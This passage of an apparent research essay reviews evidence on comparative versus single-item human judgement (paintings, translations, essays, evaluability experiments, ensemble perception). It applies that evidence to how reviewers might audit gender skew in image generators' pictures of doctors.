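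The order of the tasks may have favoured comparison, because the experts always scored the paintings first and already knew them when they compared them after a two-day break. On the other hand, while scoring they could consult reference paintings for every level of the scale, and reviewers in a bias audit often have no such references.

Comparing had the largest advantage over rating for overall quality and artistic conception, and the smallest for coloration. If the same holds for bias, comparison should help more with a vague question ("Which set is more biased?") than with a concrete one ("Which set has fewer women?"). But reviewers are also more likely to interpret the vague question in different ways.

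### Giving the comparisons a scale

Preferences order the paintings but, like all comparisons, have no fixed scale. Zhao and colleagues used the scores to supply one. For each category and quality, they picked between three and six anchor paintings with scores around 2, 3 or 4, choosing those on which the experts had disagreed least. They then worked out a rating $q$ for every painting with a method that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. All paintings start level, and each comparison between paintings $i$ and $j$ moves their ratings:

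$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + K\,(o_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses, $E_{ij}$ is the result that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the step size. An unexpected win moves a rating more than an expected win does. After each pass through all the comparisons, the method pulls every anchor 15% of the way back towards the rating corresponding to its score. Finally, an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors converts the ratings to the 1–5 scale.

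As a check, the team repeated the exercise with a version of Bradley and Terry's model that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and 0.282 without. Since both methods used the same judgements and anchors, this mainly shows that the choice of statistical method matters little, not that the scores are right. The team describe the result as a scale on which these experts agree, not a universal one.

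A bias auditor could borrow the idea by mixing in sets of portraits with known numbers of women, say one, two and four out of eight. Reviewers would compare each model's set with these and with the other models' sets. The auditor could then report that model A's output looks about as skewed as a set with one woman in eight, which is more informative than reporting that it looks more skewed than model B's. The comparison would not show what share of women is right.

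### Seeing two at once, or choosing between them

Zhao and colleagues' experts saw two paintings when they compared and one when they scored, so both the number of paintings shown and the kind of judgment changed. A study of machine translation comes closer to separating the effects of these two changes. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the output of translation systems in three ways. In the usual method, a translator sees one translation and marks each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In the second method, the translator marks errors in the same way but sees two systems' translations side by side. In the third method, the translator also sees two translations but only says that one is a little better, that one is much better, or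 that they are about the same.

The same three translators judged each text in all three ways. The table shows how well they agreed on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| On the screen | Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | Mark errors | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Two translations | Mark errors in both | 0.25 | 0.36 |
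| Two translations | Say which is better | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement among translators rose most when they kept the detailed task but saw a second translation alongside the first. It rose much less when they gave a simple preference instead. The differences were small, and Song and colleagues found that the side-by-side formats did not significantly increase agreement among these experts, though they suggest that crowd workers might benefit more.

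The change in consistency was much larger. When two systems made the same mistake, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it in both only 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German. With the two side by side, they did so 68% and 79% of the time. Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that the translators had not seen together, to 47% and 64%, a gain about half as large. The team think side-by-side work may have sharpened the translators' standards in general. Another possibility is practice, because the one-at-a-time marks dated from 2023 and the rest from 2024.

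Seeing translations side by side also seems to have helped translators find errors they had missed. For one Chinese-to-English system, the team reviewed 50 passages and found many errors of meaning that translators had marked only when they saw two translations together. Translators were also less likely to report differences between equally good translations when they saw them side by side. They gave both translations the same score in 17% of cases for Chinese and 12% for German, compared with about 7% when they saw them separately. The team suspect that some of the small differences in the separate scores were noise.

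The neighbouring translation did not seem to distort the scores either. One system was shown beside two different systems and received almost the same score each time. That is only one case, but an auditor would want the same stability from reviewers who score model A's pictures of doctors with model B's on the same screen. Translation errors are easier to identify than bias, though, because a mistranslated word is wrong regardless of what the other system wrote, whereas no single picture of a male doctor is an error.

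### Captions, taste and easy pairs

In a small test reported in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how well ten captions described their images, from 1 to 5. They also made ten choices between captioned images and ten between two captions for the same image. To compare agreement across the formats, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and left out ties. The average kappa between pairs of participants was 0.69 for the converted ratings, 0.85 for choices between different images and 0.78 for choices between captions of the same image.

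The 0.85 is high largely because the questions were easy. The two options in those pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, according to ratings in the dataset the captions came from, and seven of the eight participants gave identical answers to all ten questions. The researchers acknowledge that the large gaps made many of the decisions straightforward. Choices between captions of the same image are a fairer test, because the average gap was only 1.16 points. The ten captions in the rating task were further apart, with an average gap of 1.39, yet people still agreed more when choosing than when rating. With eight people and ten questions, this result is suggestive at best. Choosing also saved hardly any time, at about 9.5 seconds per question against 10.2 for rating, since people had two captions to read.

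The same problem would arise in a bias audit that compared a model showing one woman out of eight people with a model showing seven out of eight. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly, but the auditor would learn little about how well they can tell three from four. A fair test of the two formats needs pairs that are equally hard in both.

People do not always agree more when they compare than when they rate. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a study of how people judge art, found that five participants took 10.71 seconds per item when comparing and 27.28 when rating, but the correlation between participants was 30% lower for comparisons. Five people are too few to settle the question, but some results like this are to be expected where personal taste matters, because changing the format can reduce noise but cannot make people want the same thing. Comparisons may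 likewise fail to increase agreement among reviewers who disagree about what fair representation looks like.

### What examiners gain by comparing

Much of the research on comparative judgement comes from education, where examiners compare essays in pairs instead of marking them. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets from education and other disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. An audit of 50 image sets would then need 250 comparisons, since each comparison covers two sets. Kinnear and colleagues also recommend raising the usual threshold for scale separation reliability from 0.7 to 0.8. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in the final scores reflects real differences between the items.

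*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, an earlier analysis of 49 assessments by Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, reports that reliability is generally high but varies widely between assessments. These collections show that comparisons can produce a reliable scale, but they only cover assessments that used comparisons, so they don't show whether ratings would have done worse.

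Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, offer a different explanation for the method's success. Normally a single examiner marks each essay. In comparative judgement, many examiners see each essay, and a statistical model combines their decisions and removes differences in leniency. Marking might do just as well if many examiners marked each essay and a model combined their marks in the same way.

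Benton and Gallacher tested this on 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had compared the essays in pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. Another 17 examiners had each marked all 150. The researchers replaced each real comparison with an imitation. For example, if the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, the researchers looked up the first marker's marks for those two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner. They then fed the imitation comparisons into the same kind of statistical model.

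The study judged the resulting scores by how well they matched the pupils' results in other English assessments. Scores from the real comparisons correlated 0.57 with coursework marks in English language and 0.61 with results in English literature. Scores from the imitations correlated 0.56 and 0.65. With the number of judgements and the statistics held constant, putting two essays side by side made no difference. Each comparison was quicker than marking, since an examiner needed 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and about 7 to mark one. However, the method used so many comparisons that it took about as long as having three examiners mark every essay, and it predicted the other results only about as well as having two examiners mark them.

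Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, looked at single decisions instead of combined scores. In 16 of 20 datasets, marks predicted which of two pupils did better elsewhere more accurately than an examiner's direct choice between their work. The datasets came from a smaller number of exercises, so they are not 20 independent tests. In an earlier study by Gill and Bramley, examiners were better at relative judgements than absolute ones. Gill suggests this may be because the examiners who made absolute judgements had no mark scheme describing what each mark requires. Reviewers in a bias audit often have no such document either, which makes the earlier result more relevant to them. Gill's explanation also suggests that clear descriptions of each point on the scale could give reviewers some of the help that a second model's pictures would.

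The newest test compared paired judgments with quick scoring. In Walland and Benton's *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (2026), examiners placed each essay in one of a few broad levels for content and again for technical accuracy. This took 3.13 minutes per essay, while comparing two essays took 3.65. With three examiners per essay, the quick scores correlated 0.71 with marks on a similar essay and took 157 hours per 1,000 essays. Comparisons reached the same correlation with ten per essay, which took 304 hours. The methods showed no statistically significant difference in how well they predicted marks on the similar essay, and each method used different essays, so the ranking could change. Ten comparisons per essay gave a reliability of 0.75, below the 0.8 that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

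For an auditor, the obvious alternative to side-by-side comparison is therefore ratings from several reviewers on a coarse scale, corrected for leniency. A single reviewer's uncorrected score is too weak a baseline.

Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) write in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that advocates of the method say psychologists have firmly established that people are better at comparing, but rarely cite anything beyond Thurstone and the experimental psychologist Donald Laming. Laming did write that all judgements are comparisons, but in the same passage he called them "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can put things in order but can hardly say how far apart they are. He also thought that people without an objective basis for comparison are very open to suggestion. In an audit, a screen that invites reviewers to find biases could be such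 a suggestion.

Kelly and colleagues also note that Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting samples. Someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up judging each against an internal standard instead. Sixteen small portraits on one screen are closer to Thurstone's materials than essays are, so this objection is weaker for image audits. Kelly and colleagues do not consider the method fundamentally flawed, but they want its advocates to assemble the supporting evidence they expect exists in other fields.

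### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most of the results in favour of comparison are about agreement, and judges can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that a reviewer's impression of a set is the sum of three things: the set's true skew, an error that all the reviewers share, and noise of the reviewer's own. The shared error might arise because everyone takes glossy, stock-photo portraits for biased ones. If the three parts are unrelated and have variances $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the correlation between two reviewers is

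$$\frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The average of a very large panel has almost no noise left, but it keeps the shared error. Its correlation with the true skew is

$$\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

If all three variances are 1, two reviewers' judgments correlate at 0.67. If comparison halves the noise variance, agreement rises to 0.80, which would look like a clear success in any of the studies above. But the large panel's correlation with the true skew stays at 0.71.

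Kelly and colleagues describe a real case in which school students and teachers separately compared pupils' accounts of a chemistry experiment. The students valued factual recall and the teachers valued scientific explanation, yet both groups produced highly reliable scales, with reliability coefficients of 0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers. From the coefficients alone, a reader would have no reason to prefer the teachers' scale.

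Removing judges whose choices fit the statistical model badly, a common practice, can make this worse. Walland and Benton removed one of their 15 examiners for this reason. Kelly and colleagues find such removals hard to reconcile with the claim that the method is valid because it pools many expert views. In a bias audit, the reviewer who fits badly may be the only one who belongs to the group that the pictures demean. Removing that person would raise the reliability but discard the judgments that revealed the bias.

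Zhao and colleagues also tested whether paintings from high, medium and low tiers came out in the right order under each format. They did 92% of the time with preferences and 86% of the time with scores. This looks more like a test of accuracy, but experts set the tiers through discussion, so it too measures a form of agreement.

Evidence on accuracy is mixed. Workers in Shah and colleagues' study made fewer mistakes when choosing between items than when rating them, though often only slightly fewer. The exam studies, which used pupils' other results as an outside check, found no general advantage for direct comparison. Goffin and Olson's review *Is It All Relative?* offers the evidence most favourable to comparison. It covers research on how people judge themselves and others, including employees' job performance and personality traits, and found that ratings were more valid when raters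 explicitly compared a person with other people than when they used a scale that mentioned nobody else.

The comparative format in that review can still be a rating. A manager may score an employee relative to colleagues without choosing between two of them. An auditor could similarly ask reviewers how skewed a set of images is "compared with what other image generators produce". But a manager usually knows the other employees, and a reviewer who has never seen another generator's images of doctors would have to guess.

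### From paintings and essays to sets of doctors

The painting specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study, the translators in Song and colleagues' study and the examiners in the exam studies were all professionals with years of practice at similar judgements. They probably share standards that a mixed group of untrained reviewers does not. Untrained reviewers could therefore find comparison more useful, because they have no trained sense of a scale to rely on, or less useful, because they may notice different things in the same pair.

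The studies also differ from a bias audit in what people judged. People saw paintings, captions, translated passages or pupils' work, either one at a time or in pairs. None of the studies asked them to judge how often something appears in a collection. A reviewer who compares two sets of images of doctors must first form an impression of each set's mix, and any error in those impressions carries over into the comparison. Showing a second set also doesn't give the reviewer a larger sample from the first model.

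Finally, most of the judges in these studies were deciding which item was better, and they broadly agreed on what "better" meant. Minni and colleagues' participants could even check each caption against the image. People reviewing generated images of doctors usually have no such standard to check against. The studies therefore give some reason to expect more consistent answers about which set has fewer women, but much less reason to expect that reviewers will recognise the difference as bias.

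## Why one model's output is hard to judge alone

Suppose a third image generator, model C, answers the prompt "a doctor" with six men and two women. A reviewer who sees only these eight pictures can count the women but still has to decide whether two is too few. How hard that is depends on evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad when seeing it alone. Hsee and colleagues argue that low evaluability explains why people can judge the same things differently when they see them side by side than when they see them one at a time.

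A value can be hard to evaluate even when the judge knows exactly what it means. In one of their examples, a traveller in a foreign country learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night. The traveller knows what $50 is worth but can't tell whether the price is good without knowing what other rooms there cost. A local would know, so evaluability depends on the judge as well as on the thing judged. Someone who studies the medical workforce may find two women in eight easy to judge, while an untrained reviewer may find it hard.

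### What a judge can make of a single value

A judge who knows only that higher values are better can't tell whether a single value is good or bad. Hsee and colleagues expect such judges to give every value about the same middling rating on average, though individual guesses may vary widely. If so, reviewers who don't know how many women to expect would give similar average scores to image sets with one, two or three women.

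Knowing a neutral point helps, because the judge can call values above it good and values below it bad. But values on the same side still get similar ratings. If reviewers take half as the neutral point, one, two and three women in eight are all too few and will get nearly the same score. If they take a quarter, one is too few, two is neutral and three is more than enough.

Reviewers who know the worst and best possible values can place any value in between. A given difference also counts for more when the range is narrow. If reviewers know that image generators produce between zero and four women in eight, the step from one woman to two covers a quarter of the range, but it would cover half if they knew the range was one to three.

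Hsee and colleagues tested these predictions on 294 students, who acted as university admissions officers. Each student rated one foreign applicant, Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good) after seeing her score on an exam in her own country. The researchers varied both Jane's score and what the students knew about other people's scores.

| What the students knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
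|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about other scores rated Jane only 0.71 points higher when she scored 1,400 than when she scored 1,100, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among students who knew the range of scores, the difference was 5.26 points. When students knew the average, which was between 1,200 and 1,300, their ratings jumped between those two scores but did not differ significantly between scores on the same side of the average.

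Ratings can stay flat even when the quantities being judged differ enormously. In a survey that Hsee and colleagues cite, separate groups of people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Real reviewers usually know more about the category than the students in the top row did, and that knowledge can mislead them. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which students judged a friend who gave them a $45 scarf more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat. The scarf came from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and the coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Similarly, a reviewer who pictures surgeons as mostly men may see nothing odd in two women among eight surgeons, but be startled by two women among eight nurses. If so, skews that match the reviewer's own stereotype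 are the hardest to notice in a single model's output.

### When a second option reverses the verdict

Evaluability also affects how people weigh one quality against another. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 202 students what they would pay for one or both of two CD changers (players that hold several discs). One had 0.003% distortion and held 5 discs, and the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most CD changers have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion.

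| Told the range of distortion? | Players shown | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both | $228 | $204 |
| No | One | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One | $222 | $177 |

When students saw only one player and weren't told the range of distortion ratings, they could tell that 20 discs was a lot, but not whether 0.01% was much distortion. Those who saw the larger player offered more than those who saw the other one. Students who saw both could tell which sounded better, and offered more for that one. Once students knew the range, the better-sounding player got higher offers whether they saw one or both.

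In an audit, the share of women is hard to judge alone, like distortion, while the polish of the portraits is easy to judge, like disc capacity. Reviewers can see at a glance that eight portraits are sharp and well lit, so they may form a good impression of a lone set despite its skew. If they also see a second model's set, they should give more weight to the share of women. A side-by-side display should help most with qualities that reviewers care about but cannot place on a scale without a comparison, such as the mix of sexes, ages or skin tones.

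Side-by-side comparison should help least with an obvious slur or caricature. Hsee and colleagues note that yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a vase is broken, are often easy to judge alone because everyone knows the alternative.

Side-by-side display could even lead reviewers to give less weight to demeaning content. In another study that Hsee and colleagues review, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who judged them separately rated the clean candidate higher, but people who saw both voted for the one with the conviction. Similarly, a model might produce eight portraits of doctors, four of them women, with one portrait that is mildly demeaning. Reviewers who see only this set may report the demeaning portrait. If they see the set next to model A's seven men and one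 woman, they may decide model A is worse. The election study is imperfect evidence for this, because people voted in one condition and gave ratings in the other.

Experience seems to weaken these reversals. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes people pricing packs of baseball cards. Inexperienced traders who saw only one pack would pay more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three lesser ones, while those who saw both packs would pay more for the larger one. Experienced traders also reversed their preference, but less sharply. Untrained reviewers should therefore benefit more than specialists from seeing a second model's output, provided the comparison draws their attention to differences that matter.

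### A benchmark in place of a second model

The CD-changer study also supports an alternative to side-by-side display, which is telling reviewers what range to expect. Among students who knew the range, those who saw only the better-sounding player offered $45 more than those who saw only the other, slightly more than the $36 difference among those who saw both. A single sentence about distortion had helped students as much as seeing a second player. If bias audits are similar, telling reviewers what share of women to expect could help them as much as showing them another model's pictures, and a second model would then expose nothing that well-informed reviewers of one model would miss.

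The sentence giving the range had an effect even though students still had only a partial idea of what the distortion figure meant. They rated their understanding of it from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), averaging 1.98 without the range and 2.53 with it. Their average for disc capacity was about 3.2 in both cases.

However, giving a benchmark for only one quality can make people rely on that quality too much. Hsee also asked 98 students to price two televisions that had ratings for picture clarity and warranty. One scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. When neither rating was explained, students offered more for the clearer television in either mode. Hsee then explained that the warranty rating was a number of months. Students who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw only one now offered more for the longer warranty.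 The reversal between modes was statistically significant, but the preference for the longer warranty was not significant by itself. An auditor who gives reviewers a standard for gender but none for age or skin tone may likewise lead them to judge a lone model mainly on gender.

There is a deeper difference between distortion and the share of women. Hsee and colleagues assume that higher values are always better or always worse, and that people know which. Less distortion is always better, but more women is not always less biased, since a set of eight women would be skewed too. What matters is the distance from the reference standard $r$. Taking the pictures on the screen at face value, women are 25% of model C's doctors and 50% of model B's. Model C is closer to the standard if

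$$|0.25 - r| < |0.50 - r|, \quad \text{that is, if } r < 0.375$$

For a prompt asking for adult critical-care doctors, model C is closer if the standard is the 27.3% share of women among American attending physicians, but model B is closer if the standard is equal numbers of women and men.

Many people judge a group's share against a standard of their own, often 50%. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments on how people judge selection decisions. In one, 448 Americans read about a school principal who hired half of a pool of equally qualified applicants that was 20% women. On average, participants told that women were 20% of those hired thought the principal had discriminated against women, while those told that women were 20% of those rejected thought the principal had discriminated against men. Both groups could work out that women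 made up the same share of those hired and those rejected. Another sample, asked for the ideal share of women among those hired or those rejected, gave a median answer of 50% in both cases.

This result weakens the case for a second model, because it suggests that reviewers have a neutral point for gender. Two women among eight doctors may immediately look wrong to them. But a neutral point mainly divides good from bad, so reviewers who expect half the doctors to be women may still give similar scores to one, two and three women. A second model could help them distinguish these cases. People also don't expect equal numbers of every group. When the smaller group of applicants was people from Rhode Island, a tiny state, the pattern of judgements reversed.

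The experiments also suggest that stating a benchmark may not be enough. The participants knew that only 20% of the applicants were women, yet they seem to have judged the outcome against 50%. In a later experiment on college admissions with 604 people, asking participants to think about the facts did not help. The effect disappeared when they were asked to work out the half of the outcome they hadn't seen, such as how many applicants from each side of the city the college had rejected. The gap between the two framings was 0.83 points among people who only thought about the facts and 0.02 among those who did the calculation.

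An auditor could borrow this by asking reviewers, before they score a set, how many women they would expect among eight doctors if the workforce figure were the standard. At 27.3%, the answer is about two. But a reviewer who still objects to two women might not be mistaken. An even-handed principal's choices would depend largely on who applied, whereas the present workforce is only one of several standards for a generated image, and the reviewer may have good reasons to prefer another.

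Reference pictures can also serve as a benchmark. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with six professional annotators in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*. The annotators judged whether images from three models matched their prompts, and could answer "unsure". The 30 prompts named landmarks, artistic styles, or particular characters and products. Annotators were unsure 63% of the time when they saw only the generated image, but 2.5% of the time when they also saw three reference pictures of what the prompt named.

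The reference pictures removed most of the abstentions but raised agreement much less, and a good deal of disagreement remained. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped widely (0.25 to 0.68 without the references, 0.47 to 0.66 with them). Some annotators found a yes-or-no answer too rigid for judging similarity. When they could give graded ratings with the same references, alpha reached 0.64. An auditor who gave reviewers something to compare with could likewise get more reports of bias but only slightly more agreement about them.

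The study tested recognition, not bias, and the researchers list diversity among the topics for future work. Three photographs are enough to show what a picture of the Eiffel Tower should contain or what doctors can look like, but not how many doctors in a set of eight should be women. Judging that would require a reference set of pictures with a known mix of men and women, and somebody would have to justify that mix.

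### Differences that matter only side by side

A second model seems to supply information that reviewers lack when they judge one model alone, but it might also make them care about differences that would not matter otherwise. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and rated how happy they would be with each from 1 to 9. Other students saw only one of the figures.

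| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures seen | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four sales figures expected selling 160 copies to make them 2.92 points happier than selling 80. Among students who saw one figure, the difference was 0.43. Hsee and Zhang call this overestimate distinction bias. It did not occur between 0 and 80 copies, where the difference was 1.68 points for students who saw all four figures and 4.96 for those who saw one. Selling nothing is plainly bad, even without a comparison. By the same reasoning, reviewers should notice a set of doctors with no women even when they see only one model's output. Seeing a second model's output should most affect how they judge the difference between one woman and two or three.

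Students who saw only one sales figure were content with 80 copies, rating it 7.14, while those who also saw 160 and 240 rated it 3.34. Similarly, a set with two women in eight might seem acceptable alone but poor beside a set with four. The low rating may mean that the second set exposed a fault, or that the display made an ordinary difference look large, and we cannot tell which from the ratings.

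In a further experiment, Hsee and Zhang had students in China choose between two tasks for other students, one with a 5-gram chocolate and the other with a 15-gram chocolate. The choosers, who knew about both chocolates, predicted that the recipients would enjoy the larger one much more (2.67 against 0.47 on a scale from −4 to 4). The recipients, who knew only about their own, enjoyed the two sizes about equally (1.65 for the larger and 1.94 for the smaller). A reviewer who compares image generators is in the choosers' position, but many users see only one generator's pictures. The reviewer may therefore overestimate how much users would notice or mind a difference between two women and three.

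The evidence for distinction bias is mixed. Hsee was involved in most of these experiments, so replications by other teams are especially useful. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the 2004 studies with 824 people recruited online. They replicated the poetry result, but their repeat of the other study, about how people feel after working through 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words, did not consistently show the effect. Hsee and Zhang themselves found no gap between the two modes when they replaced sales figures with a professor's grades, which students already know how to judge.

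Distinction bias is only a limited objection to side-by-side audits. It concerns how happy one person will be with one outcome, and Hsee and colleagues say their similar warning about joint evaluation applies mainly when the aim is to make the eventual experience as good as possible. Bias audits often have a different aim. If the share of women in a model's pictures of doctors falls from three in eight to one in eight, every individual user may miss the change, yet it may still affect how millions of pictures portray doctors. The objection is stronger when auditors use reviewers' reactions to predict what users will find offensive.

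A side-by-side display may also change which reactions reviewers feel they can justify. In *Beyond preference reversal*, Li and Hsee (2019) distinguish evaluability from justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base a decision on an attribute. The number of programs a job candidate has written is a proper basis for hiring a programmer but hard to judge alone, and it has more effect when people see candidates together. Membership of a minority group that faces discrimination is easy to judge, but people feel they should not base the decision on it. Across four experiments, Li and Hsee found that attributes that are easy to judge but hard to justify using had more effect when people saw one option at a time.

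Reviewers in a bias audit presumably feel entitled to consider sex and race, since the task is to look for bias. They are more likely to leave out impressions that are harder to put into words. A reviewer who sees only model A's pictures may report that the women look decorative, which is the presentational bias that Hartley and Fisher described. With model B's pictures alongside, the same reviewer may drop that remark and report the difference in numbers, which is easier to defend. This is a guess from Li and Hsee's theory, since they did not study image audits, but an auditor could check it by comparing the written reports from the two displays.

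Sunstein (2018) concludes that neither rating options one at a time nor comparing them side by side is reliable by default. People who see only one option may neglect something important because they can't evaluate it. Seeing two may lead them to give too much weight to whatever difference the comparison makes obvious. He thinks the right method depends on the goal, and lists preventing discrimination as one possible goal.

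Sunstein also warns that sellers can exploit buyers whether they see products alone or side by side. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, he says that a seller whose product will appear alone should show off a good feature that buyers can easily evaluate. If buyers will compare products, the seller should offer an easy comparison on something that seems important, whether or not it matters. A developer could do the same with an image generator, presenting it alone with eight handsome portraits or next to a rival that draws no women. In a side-by-side audit, the developer of one model should therefore not choose the others.

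## Seeing a skew across many images

People judging Jane's exam score or the distortion of the CD players were given the numbers and only had to interpret them. Reviewers have to estimate the share of women among a model's doctors from the pictures, which are only a sample of what the model would generate. The second premise of the argument for showing models together is that the gains from comparison carry over to skews in sets. That premise could fail because people may be bad at judging the make-up of a set, or because the set may be a bad guide to the model.

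### One large table or ten small ones

Some of the closest experiments are about pay. Brake's *Perceiving Subtle Sexism* describes one from 1986 by the psychologist Faye Crosby and her colleagues, in which male college students read about a company and judged whether it discriminated against women. Students who read the material case by case perceived less discrimination than those who saw it all at once. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes the set-up that several of these studies used. Students saw data from a fictional company where sex discrimination was rife in all ten departments. Half saw the sex, performance and salary data for every department in one large table, while the other half saw one department at a time. Those with the large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

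Both halves had the same facts, so the layout must have made the difference. Crosby's explanation, as Brake reports it, is that people who see a single case think of an innocent reason for it. For example, a company might set pay by job level, seniority, education and a rating of motivation. If a man and a woman earn very different salaries but also differ slightly on one of these criteria, nobody can be sure that sex explains the gap. A reader who sees many such pairs together finds the innocent reasons harder to believe.

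Simple arithmetic supports that reader. If innocent reasons put women behind in half of all departments and ahead in the other half, women would be behind in all ten departments at only one company in 1,024, since $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$. Likewise, one picture of a male doctor needs no explanation, but a model that drew women half the time would produce a set of eight doctors with at most one woman only 3.5% of the time. Reviewers who see a model's pictures one at a time are like the students who saw one department at a time, and may excuse each picture separately.

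Some kinds of unfairness are harder to see in a table than others. For *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), Rutte and colleagues also invented a company with ten departments and showed people the qualifications and salaries of its men and women. One sex always earned too little for its qualifications. People easily detected this when the better-qualified sex had the lower salary. They found it harder when the better-qualified sex earned more but the gap was out of proportion, as when slightly better-qualified men earned far more.

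If that carries over to pictures, reviewers should notice a model that draws mostly men in a mostly female profession, but may miss one that exaggerates a real majority. Midjourney did the latter in Choi and colleagues' study, raising the share of men among critical-care doctors from about 73% to 91%. Rutte and colleagues also found that people judged the same kind of discrimination more unfair when women lost out than when men did. Reviewers might therefore object less to DALL-E 3, which drew 78% of these doctors as women, than to an equally large error in the other direction.

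Another experiment, *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action* (Cordova, 1992), compared aggregate with case-by-case data on wages. According to Opotow (1992), in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, people in both groups could recognise that women earned less, but only those with the aggregate data attributed the gap to sex discrimination. An audit may therefore lose little by showing pictures one at a time if auditors only ask which set has fewer women, but it may lose a good deal if they ask whether the model is biased.

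I would not read these results as proof that a large display makes people more accurate, however.

The company in Gilbert's description really did discriminate, so anybody who suspected it was right. The table may have made people better at detecting discrimination (higher sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or only more willing to report it (a lower response criterion). To tell which, we would also need to test people on a fair company. Hsee and Li give a reason to worry about the criterion. Their framing effect, in which people expect equal shares in whichever group they see, appeared whether or not the decision-maker was discriminatory. It also appeared among Americans, Asians and Europeans, and for race and political orientation as well as gender. A display that makes a whole set of images easy to take in may also make people more likely to judge a fair model biased.

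More importantly, all ten departments belonged to one company, and the students saw no second company for comparison. The pay experiments therefore support showing reviewers more of one model's output together, but they are not evidence for or against adding another model. The nearest equivalent of the large table would be a page of one model's pictures for ten occupations, with a row for each. Such a page can show a pattern that the pictures of doctors alone cannot. If a model draws seven men and one woman as doctors, and seven women and one man as nurses, it has drawn equal numbers of men and women overall, and the skew is visible only when the pictures are grouped by occupation.

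### Judging a crowd at a glance

People can form an impression of a crowd without counting faces. Psychologists use the term ensemble perception, or ensemble coding, for quickly extracting a summary, such as an average or a ratio, from a whole set of things. In *Gender differences in crowd perception*, Bai, Leib and colleagues (2015) showed people crowds of similar faces and asked them to scroll through a series of blended faces until they found the crowd's average. Women were generally more accurate than men.

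An auditor sometimes needs to know the mix of faces as well as the average, because four very masculine faces and four very feminine ones can have the same average as eight androgynous ones. People can estimate proportions too. In an experiment in Goodale's *Ensemble Coding and Perceptions of Belonging* (2018), 91 internet users saw grids of eight faces for half a second each. The grids contained zero, two, four, six or eight men, and people picked the matching mix on a scale from zero to ten men in ten. Each extra man in the grid raised the average answer by 1.03 men in ten. Since one in eight equals 1.25 in ten, people slightly understated the differences between grids.

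The number of men accounted for about 78% of the variation in the answers. A rough calculation from that figure and the slope suggests that a single answer was typically off by 1 to 1.5 people out of eight. That is impressive for a half-second look, but a viewer with that error would often confuse a set containing two women with one containing three. The number of men in the grids varied in steps of two, so the experiment did not test finer distinctions.

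Goodale's participants also drew conclusions from a single grid. The more men a group contained, the more sexist they expected its norms to be. For each extra man, women's sense that they would belong in the group fell by 0.46 points on a nine-point scale, while men's rose by 0.25. Some reviewers may therefore react to model A's seven men without seeing model B's grid, and their reaction may depend on their own gender.

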